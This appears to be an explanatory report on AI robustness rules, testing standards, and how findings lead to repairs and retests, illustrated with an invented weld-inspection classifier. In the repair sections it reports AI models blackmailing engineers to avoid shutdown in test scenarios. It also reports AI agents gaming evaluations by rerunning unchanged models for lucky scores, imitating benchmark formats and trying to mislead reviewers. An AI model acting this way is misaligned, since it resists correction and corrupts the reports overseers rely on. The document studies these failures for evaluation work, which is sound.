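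Under the act, a notified body can examine the training and test data where relevant, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable means has failed. This order makes sense for a claim about robustness to blur, but the strongest tests of robustness to deliberate attacks need access to the model, and the notified body may have to argue for it.

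The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a provider to explain its system, give access to it and preserve its records. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Because the provider doesn't hire the assessor, this arrangement removes some of the pressure on evaluators described earlier.

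### Why "appropriate" gives no pass mark

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" but sets no numerical pass mark. If one company sets the pass mark for its high-risk weld classifier at 80% accuracy under severity-3 blur and another sets it at 95%, nothing in the article makes either figure wrong. The phrase gives little help in choosing a figure, because almost any classifier would do better with more data, and nobody could comply if the phrase had no limits. Article 9 requires providers to define their thresholds in advance, so each company sets its own pass mark and has to defend it if an authority asks.

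The legislators left out a number because the act covers exam grading, medical devices and police software, and no single figure would be sensible for all of them. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Lost in Vagueness* and instead criticize the standards that are supposed to supply the missing detail.

Tamponi and colleagues start from Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness and add that the intended use, the data and the type of model determine which changes matter and which tests suit them. For example, a filter that picks safe videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it rejects many good ones, while a shoplifting detector might reasonably raise false alarms to catch most thieves. "Stable performance" therefore has to be measured differently in each case.

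Two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images used different robustness tests. In the first, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A standard that required only attack tests would suit the first system but might miss the second system's most likely failure.

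Tamponi and colleagues conclude from this that general standards alone will leave providers to make arbitrary choices. The Commission's own documents differ on how specific the standards should be. In one report, its Joint Research Centre calls for a few standards that apply to every sector and are also clear enough for specific uses, a combination Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. In its formal request to the standards bodies, however, the Commission allows specifications for particular sectors and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them.

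Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered approach, in which general standards would set the principles and vocabulary, and standards for each field would list the changes that its systems are likely to encounter, with causes and remedies. A public repository of good practice, which providers could add to, would stay current between official updates.

The diagnosis seems right to me as far as the choice of tests goes, and the medical comparison supports it.

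A repository of likely changes would be less help in setting thresholds. A weld plant could learn from it to test for blur, but somebody would still have to decide how many missed defects are tolerable. Providers would also have an incentive to add lenient tests to the repository. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no enforcement record from which to judge how arbitrary providers' choices will be.

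Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the EU AI Act's article on robustness into a checklist in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They match it with stress tests, drift detection, fault injection, attack testing, backup components, handover to a person and checks on the model's confidence scores. An assessor could use the list to see which kinds of evidence exist, but not to decide what result is good enough.

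*Article 15*, an interpretation of the law by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no question on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". The answer for the weld classifier's first report would be "yes", although the classifier missed both pass marks.

In their legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also identify shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. They note that earlier legal work had paid little attention to how either article treats robustness and cybersecurity.

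### What the technical standards add

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish a series on the robustness of neural networks under the number 24029. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC can adopt such documents, and their joint committee, JTC 21, also writes its own for the AI Act. Tamponi and colleagues give the position in November 2025:

| Document | What it covers | Status in November 2025 |
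|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess neural networks | Adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Not adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Methods for adversarial robustness and distribution shift | Planned |
| AI trustworthiness framework (JTC 21) | Robustness among several other properties | Planned |
| Specifications for computer vision and for language systems (JTC 21) | Two particular types of AI | Planned |

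Part 1 is a technical report that helps a tester choose a method but doesn't set a pass mark. Its definition of robustness, maintaining performance under any circumstances, has the same flaw as the one NIST borrows. European adoption doesn't make a document a harmonised standard, so a provider can't assume that following Part 1 satisfies Article 15.

The series covers only neural networks, so a company that uses decision trees gets little from it. Copyright also restricts access to the standards, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claim that it followed one.

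The European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, but by November 2025 they expected to finish in early 2026. In June 2026 the omnibus still described the standards as delayed. It also requires the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their product.

### Rules for developers of frontier models

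The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing.

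So the EU requires test results from these developers, but again sets no score they must reach. They must test for systemic risks, which is different from showing that a model gives stable answers when its inputs change. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, though Tamponi and colleagues find that it too leaves robustness underspecified. Following the code doesn't give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

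Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The law requires an audit of procedures, not particular robustness results, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its safety procedures faithfully without learning how often attackers get past its safeguards.

Rules for auditors, such as California's 2026 laws, may make an audit more trustworthy, but they do not require robustness results or any particular pass mark.

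The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to produce robustness results or submit to an audit.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats reliability, safety, security and resilience as characteristics of trustworthy AI. It applies to any kind of AI system, and organisations can use as much of it as they like. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that neither this framework nor the AI Act on its own specifies how to run a robustness audit.

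NIST's 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluation covers tests that software runs and scores, so it is closer to testers' daily work. It gives guidance on measurement but doesn't set a pass mark.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Systems covered | Evidence required | Reader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding | Uses in Annex III and products in Annex I | Robustness metrics, test logs and signed reports, with no set score | Authorities, notified bodies and, through the instructions, customers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
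| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations and documented adversarial testing, with no set score | AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Voluntary | Neural networks | None; it describes methods | Testers and auditors | Adopted in Europe by November 2025 |
| Harmonised standards for the AI Act | Voluntary, but they bring a presumption of conformity | High-risk systems | Not settled | Providers and notified bodies | Still delayed in June 2026 |
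| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Frontier models | Annual independent audit of procedures | Independent auditor | From 2028 |
| California's laws on auditors | Binding | Auditors rather than systems | No robustness results | Auditors and those who hire them | Passed in 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Models from the companies that signed | Independent evaluation, with no method given | Not specified | September 2026 |
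| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Any AI system | None | The organisation that uses it | 2023 |
| NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluation | Voluntary draft | AI models tested on automated benchmarks | None; it gives guidance on measurement | Testers | 2026 |

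## From a finding to a fix and a retest

The AI Act and its standards don't specify how a weld plant should repair a classifier. The first report contains two findings about version 1 of the invented plant's classifier. Under severity-3 blur, its accuracy is too low overall (Finding 1) and much lower still on one camera (Finding 2). Each finding goes through the same steps before anyone can close it.

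| Step | Who acts | What the step should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Developer, using the testers' records | The same failure on the developer's own machine |
| Severity | Testers propose, risk owner decides | A place in the queue, with reasons |
| Cause | Developer, with the people who run the line | A cause that an experiment supports, or "unknown" |
| Choice of repair | Risk owner, on the developer's advice | A repair, and a list of what it might make worse |
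| Retest | A tester who did not work on the repair | Results on new data, judged by the original pass mark |
| Closure | Internal or external auditor | "Closed" or "open", with the evidence |
| Residual risk | Risk owner | A signed acceptance, restriction or refusal |

Owotogbe and colleagues want written rules that name who investigates a problem, who chooses the corrective action and who approves continued use. They also want each problem kept on record until someone resolves it or formally accepts it. The record should show which of the two happened, because an accepted weakness is still in the system.

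The developer shouldn't close a finding alone. Someone who has spent three weeks on a repair wants it to have worked, but the bigger problem is probably that the developer's repair and tests would share the same assumptions. If the developer believes that the line shakes the cameras from side to side, both the repair and the tests will use sideways blur. A tester who starts from the claim being tested may try vertical blur and find no improvement.

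### Reproducing and ranking the failure

The developer first reproduces the failure. This is easy for Finding 2, because the supporting records contain the 50 photographs, the blur settings and the random seeds. Failures in language models are harder to reproduce, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works once in 20 attempts on average, a developer who tries it three times has an 86% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The testers should therefore record in the finding how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

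One reproduced failure doesn't show how far the problem extends. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated repair system from Anthropic's fellowship programme that starts from a single bad answer. It forms a hypothesis about the kind of question that causes the failure, writes 20 questions of that kind and 20 harmless ones that look similar, and measures how often the model goes wrong on each set. It then alters the hypothesis slightly and repeats the process. After ten rounds it has failure rates for 50 or more kinds of question. A weld tester can do much the same by hand, varying the strength and direction of the blur until the errors stop.

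The plant has to look beyond the model to rank findings. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe a method from Sandia National Laboratories in which testers measure severity by the effect on the overall system. Version 1 misses 30% of the weak camera's defective welds in badly blurred photographs, but few of that camera's photographs are so blurred, so Finding 2 accounts for only about 0.3 missed defects a day. The miss rate in sharp photographs is only 4%, yet it would let through about 3.2 defective welds a day if the other cameras photographed 90 a day, nine in ten of them sharply.

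The weak camera belongs at the top of the list if it inspects seat frames while the other cameras inspect decorative trim, even though it would rank well down the list on numbers alone. Owotogbe and colleagues would deal first with problems that have serious or repeated consequences or affect more users. That is sensible, but the risk owner still has to weigh these factors against one another.

Past frequency is a poor guide to how often a deliberate attack will happen, because an attacker who learns of a weakness will use it. The testers can instead report what the attack costs, how much skill it takes and what the attacker gains.

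### Finding the cause

The testers suspected the weak camera's mounting, its lens or its share of the training data. In the test, software added the same blur to every camera's photographs, so a loose mounting can explain the gap only if this camera's photographs were already slightly soft. The developer can check this by measuring their sharpness. If it is normal, but only 300 of the 20,000 training photographs came from this camera, the training data are the likely cause, though nobody has shown it. The developer could then train a copy of the classifier with only 300 photographs from one of the good cameras. If the copy also does badly on that camera's blurred photographs, the explanation is much stronger.

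*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training had encouraged this by accident, some other part of the training had, or the safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was "largely responsible". Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, while the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act. Better safety data made the blackmail rarer and later training didn't bring it back, which is evidence against the idea that training had encouraged it by accident.

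A failure can also come from the interaction between two parts that each work well alone. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to reproduce a suspected failure across the parts involved and to list any interactions they couldn't test.

### Where to make the repair

The plant can change the data, the training, the outputs or the equipment around the model.

| Repair to | What it can fix | What it costs | How it can hide the weakness |
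|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong labels, and conditions or cameras missing from training | Collecting and labelling | Somebody removes the hard cases from the test data too |
| Training | Reliance on features that fail under blur or attack | Computing time, often some accuracy on ordinary inputs | The model learns only the test's version of the problem |
| Outputs | Errors that the system can recognise as doubtful | More human review, more refusals | The model fails as before and a person or filter absorbs the errors |
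| Surrounding system | Causes outside the model, such as a shaking camera | Equipment, slower production, fewer features | The weakness returns when equipment wears out or the model moves elsewhere |

A data repair can remove too much data. If a plant discards its blurriest photographs as "corrupt" before training and testing, it will report better accuracy, but the line will keep producing photographs like them. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to check whether a data repair hides an existing weakness or introduces a new one.

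Output repairs are quick. The plant could start sending all of the weak camera's blurred photographs for full inspection tomorrow, whereas retraining takes weeks. But a rule that sends nearly everything to a person, like the one in the steel-inspection system, doesn't improve the classifier. Owotogbe and colleagues don't accept an output repair as sufficient evidence that the problem is resolved if the same failures remain.

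A repair to the surrounding system can help without changing the retest result. New vibration dampers would not change the accuracy at severity 3 reported in Finding 2, because software adds the blur after the camera has taken the picture. The dampers might still be worth buying if they made severity-3 blur rare, but the plant would have to show this with measurements from the line.

In a survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 73.4% of practitioners agreed with the requirement on training repairs, the second-lowest figure among the 43 requirements. Ben Braiek and Khomh also list changes to a finished model, such as combining several models or pruning one, as ways to make it more robust that take fewer resources.

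### Adversarial training and automated repair

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. This method has a better record than most defences against small pixel changes, but the classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested in 2026 still made many more mistakes under attack. The robust models in Bunzel's comparison were also less accurate on ordinary photographs. A plant concerned only about blur would therefore give up accuracy for protection it doesn't need.

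For language models, the equivalent is training on bad requests paired with good answers, and software can now do much of this work. Zhang and colleagues used one such tool, A3, to repair sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in a small open model. The repaired model failed on about 5% of the questions that A3 had generated and set aside. On an outside benchmark, its sycophancy score fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but reporting only the 5% would make the problem look nearly solved.

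A repair can also damage a model's general abilities. When the researchers took training settings they had tuned by hand for one model and used them on another, the second model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by devoting 85% of the training to general material, but then it reduced sycophancy only slightly.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, reports a larger experiment. For each of ten kinds of failure, including deception and jailbreaks, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. It could see the names of three to five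 benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but not the test questions. The researchers also held back one further benchmark without telling the agents about it.

They scored each repair by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model whose score rises from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark score fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving one score and ignoring the rest.

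For all ten failures, the leading repair beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Selected repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the automated researchers because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two figures as directly comparable.

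The results are good evidence that software can repair failures that people already know how to measure, but little evidence about whether it can repair failures without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and they didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training. Their final check was an automated audit of at most five turns of conversation, probably a much weaker test than the attacks 500 people made on published defences in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

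The experiment also supports keeping repair separate from judgement. Of 1,601 proposed methods, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (some cases fit more than one category). A human developer who can repeat the retest could also keep running it until the result looks good.

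### Why reported failures stop working as a test

If the developer adds the 240 misclassified photographs to the training data with their correct labels, the classifier could memorise them and otherwise stay the same. It would then classify all 2,000 photographs correctly when the test is repeated, but still only about 88% of new blurred photographs.

Training on close imitations of the test can have a similar effect. To stop the blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas built like those in the test. The failure rate fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the model's ethical reasoning, and to about 1% when they added more of this material. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such a repair risky because it makes misbehaviour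 harder to detect without making it much rarer.

A set of conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It looked much less like the test and was one twenty-eighth the size, yet it lowered the failure rate just as much and did better on an audit. Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models, but the result did not flatter the company, since two of its released models had trained on the imitation dilemmas.

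Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults such as one specific jailbreak, where training directly on the fault is sensible. Even then, the examples used in training can't show whether the repair worked.

### Separate data for repair, regression and retest

The plant needs four sets of photographs, and no weld should appear in more than one:

- The repair set is for training, and can include every failure in the report.
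- The tuning set is for choosing between candidate repairs.
- The regression set checks that whatever worked before still works, for example on sharp photographs, mild blur and the other cameras.
- The retest set stays with the testers until the developer has named one repair for them to judge.

Scores on a tuning set are inflated, because the best of 20 candidates scores highest partly by luck. Chen and colleagues used the held-back benchmark to choose which repairs went on to the audit and the larger models, so they treat the benchmark as a tuning set for that purpose and the audit as the test.

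Splitting the data at random isn't always enough. A3 uses 70% of its material for training and 20% for tuning, both from the same kinds of question, and keeps the other 10%, from different kinds, for the final check. The plant could similarly reserve a direction of blur that the developer never uses in training.

A regression test needs a limit on acceptable losses. Chen and colleagues reject a repair if the repaired model's 95% interval on any of three general tests lies wholly below the original model's. This rule would catch a drop from 46% to 12%, but it misses small losses. The developer can also add closed findings to the regression set. If the classifier later fails one, an old fault has returned, but passing proves little once the developer has trained on that finding.

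An outside evaluator with a limited number of test questions has to decide how many to share with the developer. Without examples, the developer may be unable to reproduce the failure, but if the evaluator shares every question, none are left for the retest. A reasonable compromise is to describe the conditions, failure rate and severity in full, share a few complete examples and hold back the rest. A hypothetical evaluator with 60 successful attacks of one type might share ten. A3 needed only one example to begin, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study managed without seeing any test questions.

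When a failure endangers people now, however, the evaluator should hand over everything at once and write new questions for the retest. The weld plant's testers can also give the developer all 2,000 photographs from the first test, because the plant takes new ones every day.

### The weld classifier's retest

The developer adds blurred copies of the training photographs and 2,000 more photographs from the weak camera, retrains the classifier and names the result version 2. The old claim no longer applies after retraining, so the quality manager signs a new one for version 2 with the same pass marks. A tester collects 2,000 fresh photographs with the same mix of cameras and defects, blurs them at severity 3 and runs both versions on all of them.

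| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 1,716 | 40 | 1,756 |
| Version 1 wrong | 150 | 94 | 244 |
| Total | 1,866 | 134 | 2,000 |

Version 1 gets 87.8% right, close to its earlier 88.0%, so the fresh photographs are about as hard as the old ones. Version 2 gets 93.3%. It fixes 150 photographs and newly breaks 40, a net gain of 110, or 5.5 points. With $b$ photographs fixed, $c$ newly broken and $n$ in total, the 95% interval for the gain is

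$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives an interval of about 4.2 to 6.8 points. If the tester had run the two versions on separate sets of 2,000 and got the same scores, the interval would have been wider, about 3.7 to 7.3, because one set might have been easier by chance.

The tester has to include photographs that version 1 got right in the retest. A retest on only version 1's 244 errors would have shown 150 repairs and none of the 40 new errors. The plant should also check whether the new errors are missed defects or false alarms. By the Renault protocol's costs, 40 newly missed defects would outweigh 150 fewer false alarms many times over.

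Version 2 is an improvement, but it does not yet meet the whole claim. Its overall interval runs from 92.1% to 94.3%, which meets the 90% mark. On the weak camera it gets 168 of 200 right, or 84.0%, with an interval from 78.3% to 88.4%. The lower end has to reach 80%, so version 2 fails on that camera.

It needed 172. If the plant responds to such a close result by adding photographs until the camera passes, each extra check gives the camera another chance to pass by luck. The tester can instead plan a larger test and fix its size beforehand. If the true accuracy is 84%, the camera would pass a test of 385 photographs only about half the time, and the plant would need roughly 1,000 photographs for a 90% chance of passing.

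The repair also reduced accuracy on the sharp versions of the fresh photographs, from 96.0% with version 1 to 95.2% with version 2. Version 2 correctly classified 22 that version 1 got wrong, but misclassified 38 that version 1 got right. The interval for this 0.8-point loss runs from just above zero to about 1.6 points. Version 2 would pass Chen and colleagues' check, because the intervals for each version's accuracy overlap.

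Whether the repair reduces errors overall depends on how common the blur is. If one photograph in ten is this blurred, version 2 gains 0.55 points from the blurred photographs and loses 0.72 from the sharp ones, so it makes slightly more errors in total. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than about one in eight is this blurred. The type of error matters too. Suppose version 2 misses no more defects in sharp photographs than version 1 did, and its 16 additional errors are all false alarms among the 1,000 sound welds. A line that takes 1,800 sharp photographs of sound welds a day would then have about 29 more false alarms a day, taking up perhaps a quarter of an hour of the inspector's time. A quality manager could reasonably accept this in return for finding more defects in blurred photographs.

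The report should then carry an entry like this:

| | Finding 1: accuracy under blur | Finding 2: weak camera under blur | Finding 3: accuracy on sharp photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first test | 1,760 of 2,000. Fail | 150 of 200. Fail | 1,920 of 2,000. No mark set |
| Cause | Too few blurred training photographs | Too few training photographs from this camera | Side effect of the repair |
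| Repair | Version 2, with blurred copies added | Version 2, with 2,000 more photographs from this camera | None |
| Version 2, retest | 1,866 of 2,000 (92.1–94.3%). Pass | 168 of 200 (78.3–88.4%). Fail | 1,904 of 2,000 (94.2–96.1%). No mark set |
| Status | Closed by the internal auditor | Open | Accepted by the quality manager |
| Reason | Meets the 90% mark on fresh photographs | Lower end is below 80% | More false alarms, no more missed defects |
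| What happens next | Joins the regression set | Full inspection of every weld from this camera until a new test passes | Acceptance ends after 12 months, or earlier if false alarms rise by more than 40 a day |

The quality manager signs and dates the decisions on Findings 2 and 3. One of Owotogbe and colleagues' respondents warned that human oversight can turn into "rubber-stamping". A manager who must write down a reason and an end date has to think about the risk at least once. If the manager accepted Finding 2, it would stay in the report as a failure, with the manager's name next to it.

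### Monitoring after release

The retest used photographs from before version 2 went into service, so somebody has to watch for changes once it is running. Owotogbe and colleagues want the plant to state what it monitors, how often, and what triggers an investigation. Software can measure the sharpness and brightness of every photograph, even if nobody has checked the weld. To monitor accuracy, the plant needs correct labels, so the inspector has to check a random sample of welds, including some that the classifier passed.

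Small samples cause false alarms. Suppose the inspector labels 50 blurred photographs from the weak camera each week and the software sends an alert whenever accuracy falls below 80%. If the true accuracy stays at 84%, chance alone will cause an alert about one week in six. Owotogbe and colleagues say people should check automated alerts before treating them as evidence of a decline. When a decline is real, the plant can pause the system or go back to an earlier version, but going back to version 1 would reopen Finding 1.

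Slow declines in accuracy are easy to miss, even in medicine. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, the US regulator had cleared or authorised over 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026. Its database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss isn't a reportable event.

Any change listed in the claim, such as retraining or a faster production line, calls for a reassessment. Owotogbe and colleagues also want one after a robustness failure and at planned intervals. One respondent cautioned against reassessing after every minor change. The scope of a reassessment can match what has changed. A new lamp on one camera calls for retesting that camera, while retraining can affect every result. The 12-month expiry date is there in case something changes without anyone noticing.

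### Changes agreed in advance

Reassessment can be slow when a regulator has to approve each new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets medical device makers agree on some changes with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. FDA's final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, specifies that the protocol must include acceptance criteria set in advance.

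If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, for a new intended use or for unrestricted replacement of the model.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also compared the two versions' results in subgroups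 of patients to confirm that the update was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse than the previous version by more than a margin set beforehand.

The EU has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment and documented it. The act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a provider can't be sure that a given retraining falls within it.

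The weld plant could write such a plan without a regulator. The plan might let the developer retrain the classifier on new photographs from the existing cameras, as long as each version meets the original pass marks on fresh data and loses no more than 1 point on sharp photographs. Version 2 would fail on the weak camera. It would also fail the non-inferiority test on sharp photographs, because its measured loss is 0.8 points but the true loss could be up to 1.6.

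## Whether evaluation reports lead to changes

At the invented weld plant, the record for version 2 links the repair to Findings 1 and 2 and gives the retest results, so it's easy to tell that the report led to the repair. People outside a company seldom see such records. They usually see a critical report and, some months later, a new version of the product, and have to guess whether the two are connected.

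### Responses, repairs and lasting improvements

A documented response states what the company changed because of a finding. A verified repair also needs a retest, by someone other than the developer, showing that the weakness has gone or shrunk. A lasting improvement must also hold up in later versions and in ordinary use. The weld plant has documented its response to both original findings, but the retest verified only the repair of Finding 1. Neither improvement can count as lasting yet, because version 2 has only just gone into service.

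Sometimes a company removes the faulty part instead of repairing it. Twitter used an algorithm to crop image previews, and both outside researchers and the company's own team confirmed that it favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, Twitter acknowledged the bias and stopped using the algorithm for most previews. Users could see that the cropping had stopped, so there was little need for a retest.

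It is harder to show that a report caused a change than to show that the change took place, because developers release new versions anyway. The evidence that the report caused it is stronger if the developer says which finding it acted on, if the system improved most where the report found it weak, and if similar systems that nobody had tested improved less.

### The Belfer Center's count

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published on 18 November by a research centre at Harvard, counts public responses to outside evaluations of the most capable AI models. Stephen Casper, who led the earlier paper on black-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

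| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0% of 179) |

The researchers called a finding adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard according to developers' own published safety frameworks. Because developers set those standards themselves, it is awkward for a company to dismiss such a finding as irrelevant.

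The researchers counted a company response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the evaluation for it. By this definition, 25 of the 179 findings (14.0%) got a company response. The researchers also found responses from policymakers to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

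Most of the 1,120 findings weren't adverse, and a company has nothing to repair when an evaluator reports that its model couldn't do something dangerous. The 86% is therefore not the share of all findings that companies ignored. The 154 are about 14% of the total.

### Why 86% is not the share left unrepaired

The study counts an undocumented repair as no response. If developers had repaired half of the 154 weaknesses without documenting the repairs, and the 25 documented mitigations all worked, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 (57%), but the study would still report no response for 86%. The 25 may also include mitigations that failed, because a company can document and attribute a mitigation that nobody has retested. The count is therefore compatible with almost any number of real repairs. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers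 consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

The Belfer count probably misses some repairs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators give the developer's staff their full private findings before publishing anything, as METR has done in pilot assessments. A developer can then fix a fault before release, and the public may never hear of it. Developers also do most of the testing themselves, and the count leaves out whatever they repaired after their own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and 68% of them were internal. A company criticised in August 2026 also had at most three and a half months to respond before the study came out.

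Two careful people could also disagree about whether a restriction on access is "proportionate". Casper has argued publicly for stronger audits, so a recount by researchers without that history would be worthwhile. Retesting a random sample of the 154 would be even more useful. If a tester checked 30 and found half of them repaired, the estimate would be crude, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, but far better than none. If a company had withdrawn the model, the tester would have to use its successor.

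Even if most of the weaknesses have been fixed, users can't tell which ones when the fixes go unreported. A hospital that reads about a weakness in a chatbot it uses has to test for it again or assume it is still there.

### The second test of commercial face analysis

A 2017 test of face classifiers has the second measurement that most of these findings lack. In May of that year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of parliamentarians, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% with darker skin. The test measured accuracy for subgroups, like the weld claim's separate pass mark for each camera, not robustness to changed conditions. All three products did badly on darker-skinned women.

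The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 with the companies' names left out, and published them with the names in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs, which nobody had shared with the companies. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and published the comparison in 2019. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate between a product's worst and best subgroups.

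| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | – | – |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | – | – |

All three companies in the first test had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. On lighter-skinned men it fell by at most 0.3 points, partly because it was already low.

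This is good evidence of a repair, and weaker but still decent evidence that publication caused it. Amazon and Kairos, the two companies that the first test left out, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, rates similar to those of the other three companies before that test. But the researchers had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they can't show that these two improved less. The error rates also exclude faces that a product failed to detect, so a company could lower its rate with a product that skips difficult faces. Refusals cause the same problem in tests of language models.

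Amazon also updated its product after researchers published its results. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that by then, both Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. Companies that had been through an earlier audit also had smaller gaps on a different set of photographs, so the improvements extended beyond the original pictures, though they may well have been limited to that task. *Saving Face* warns that public audits may give companies a reason to improve only what the auditors measured. A weld plant could make the same mistake by fixing its system's errors on motion-blurred images without checking how it handles images from an unfocused lens.

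### Official tests repeated over years

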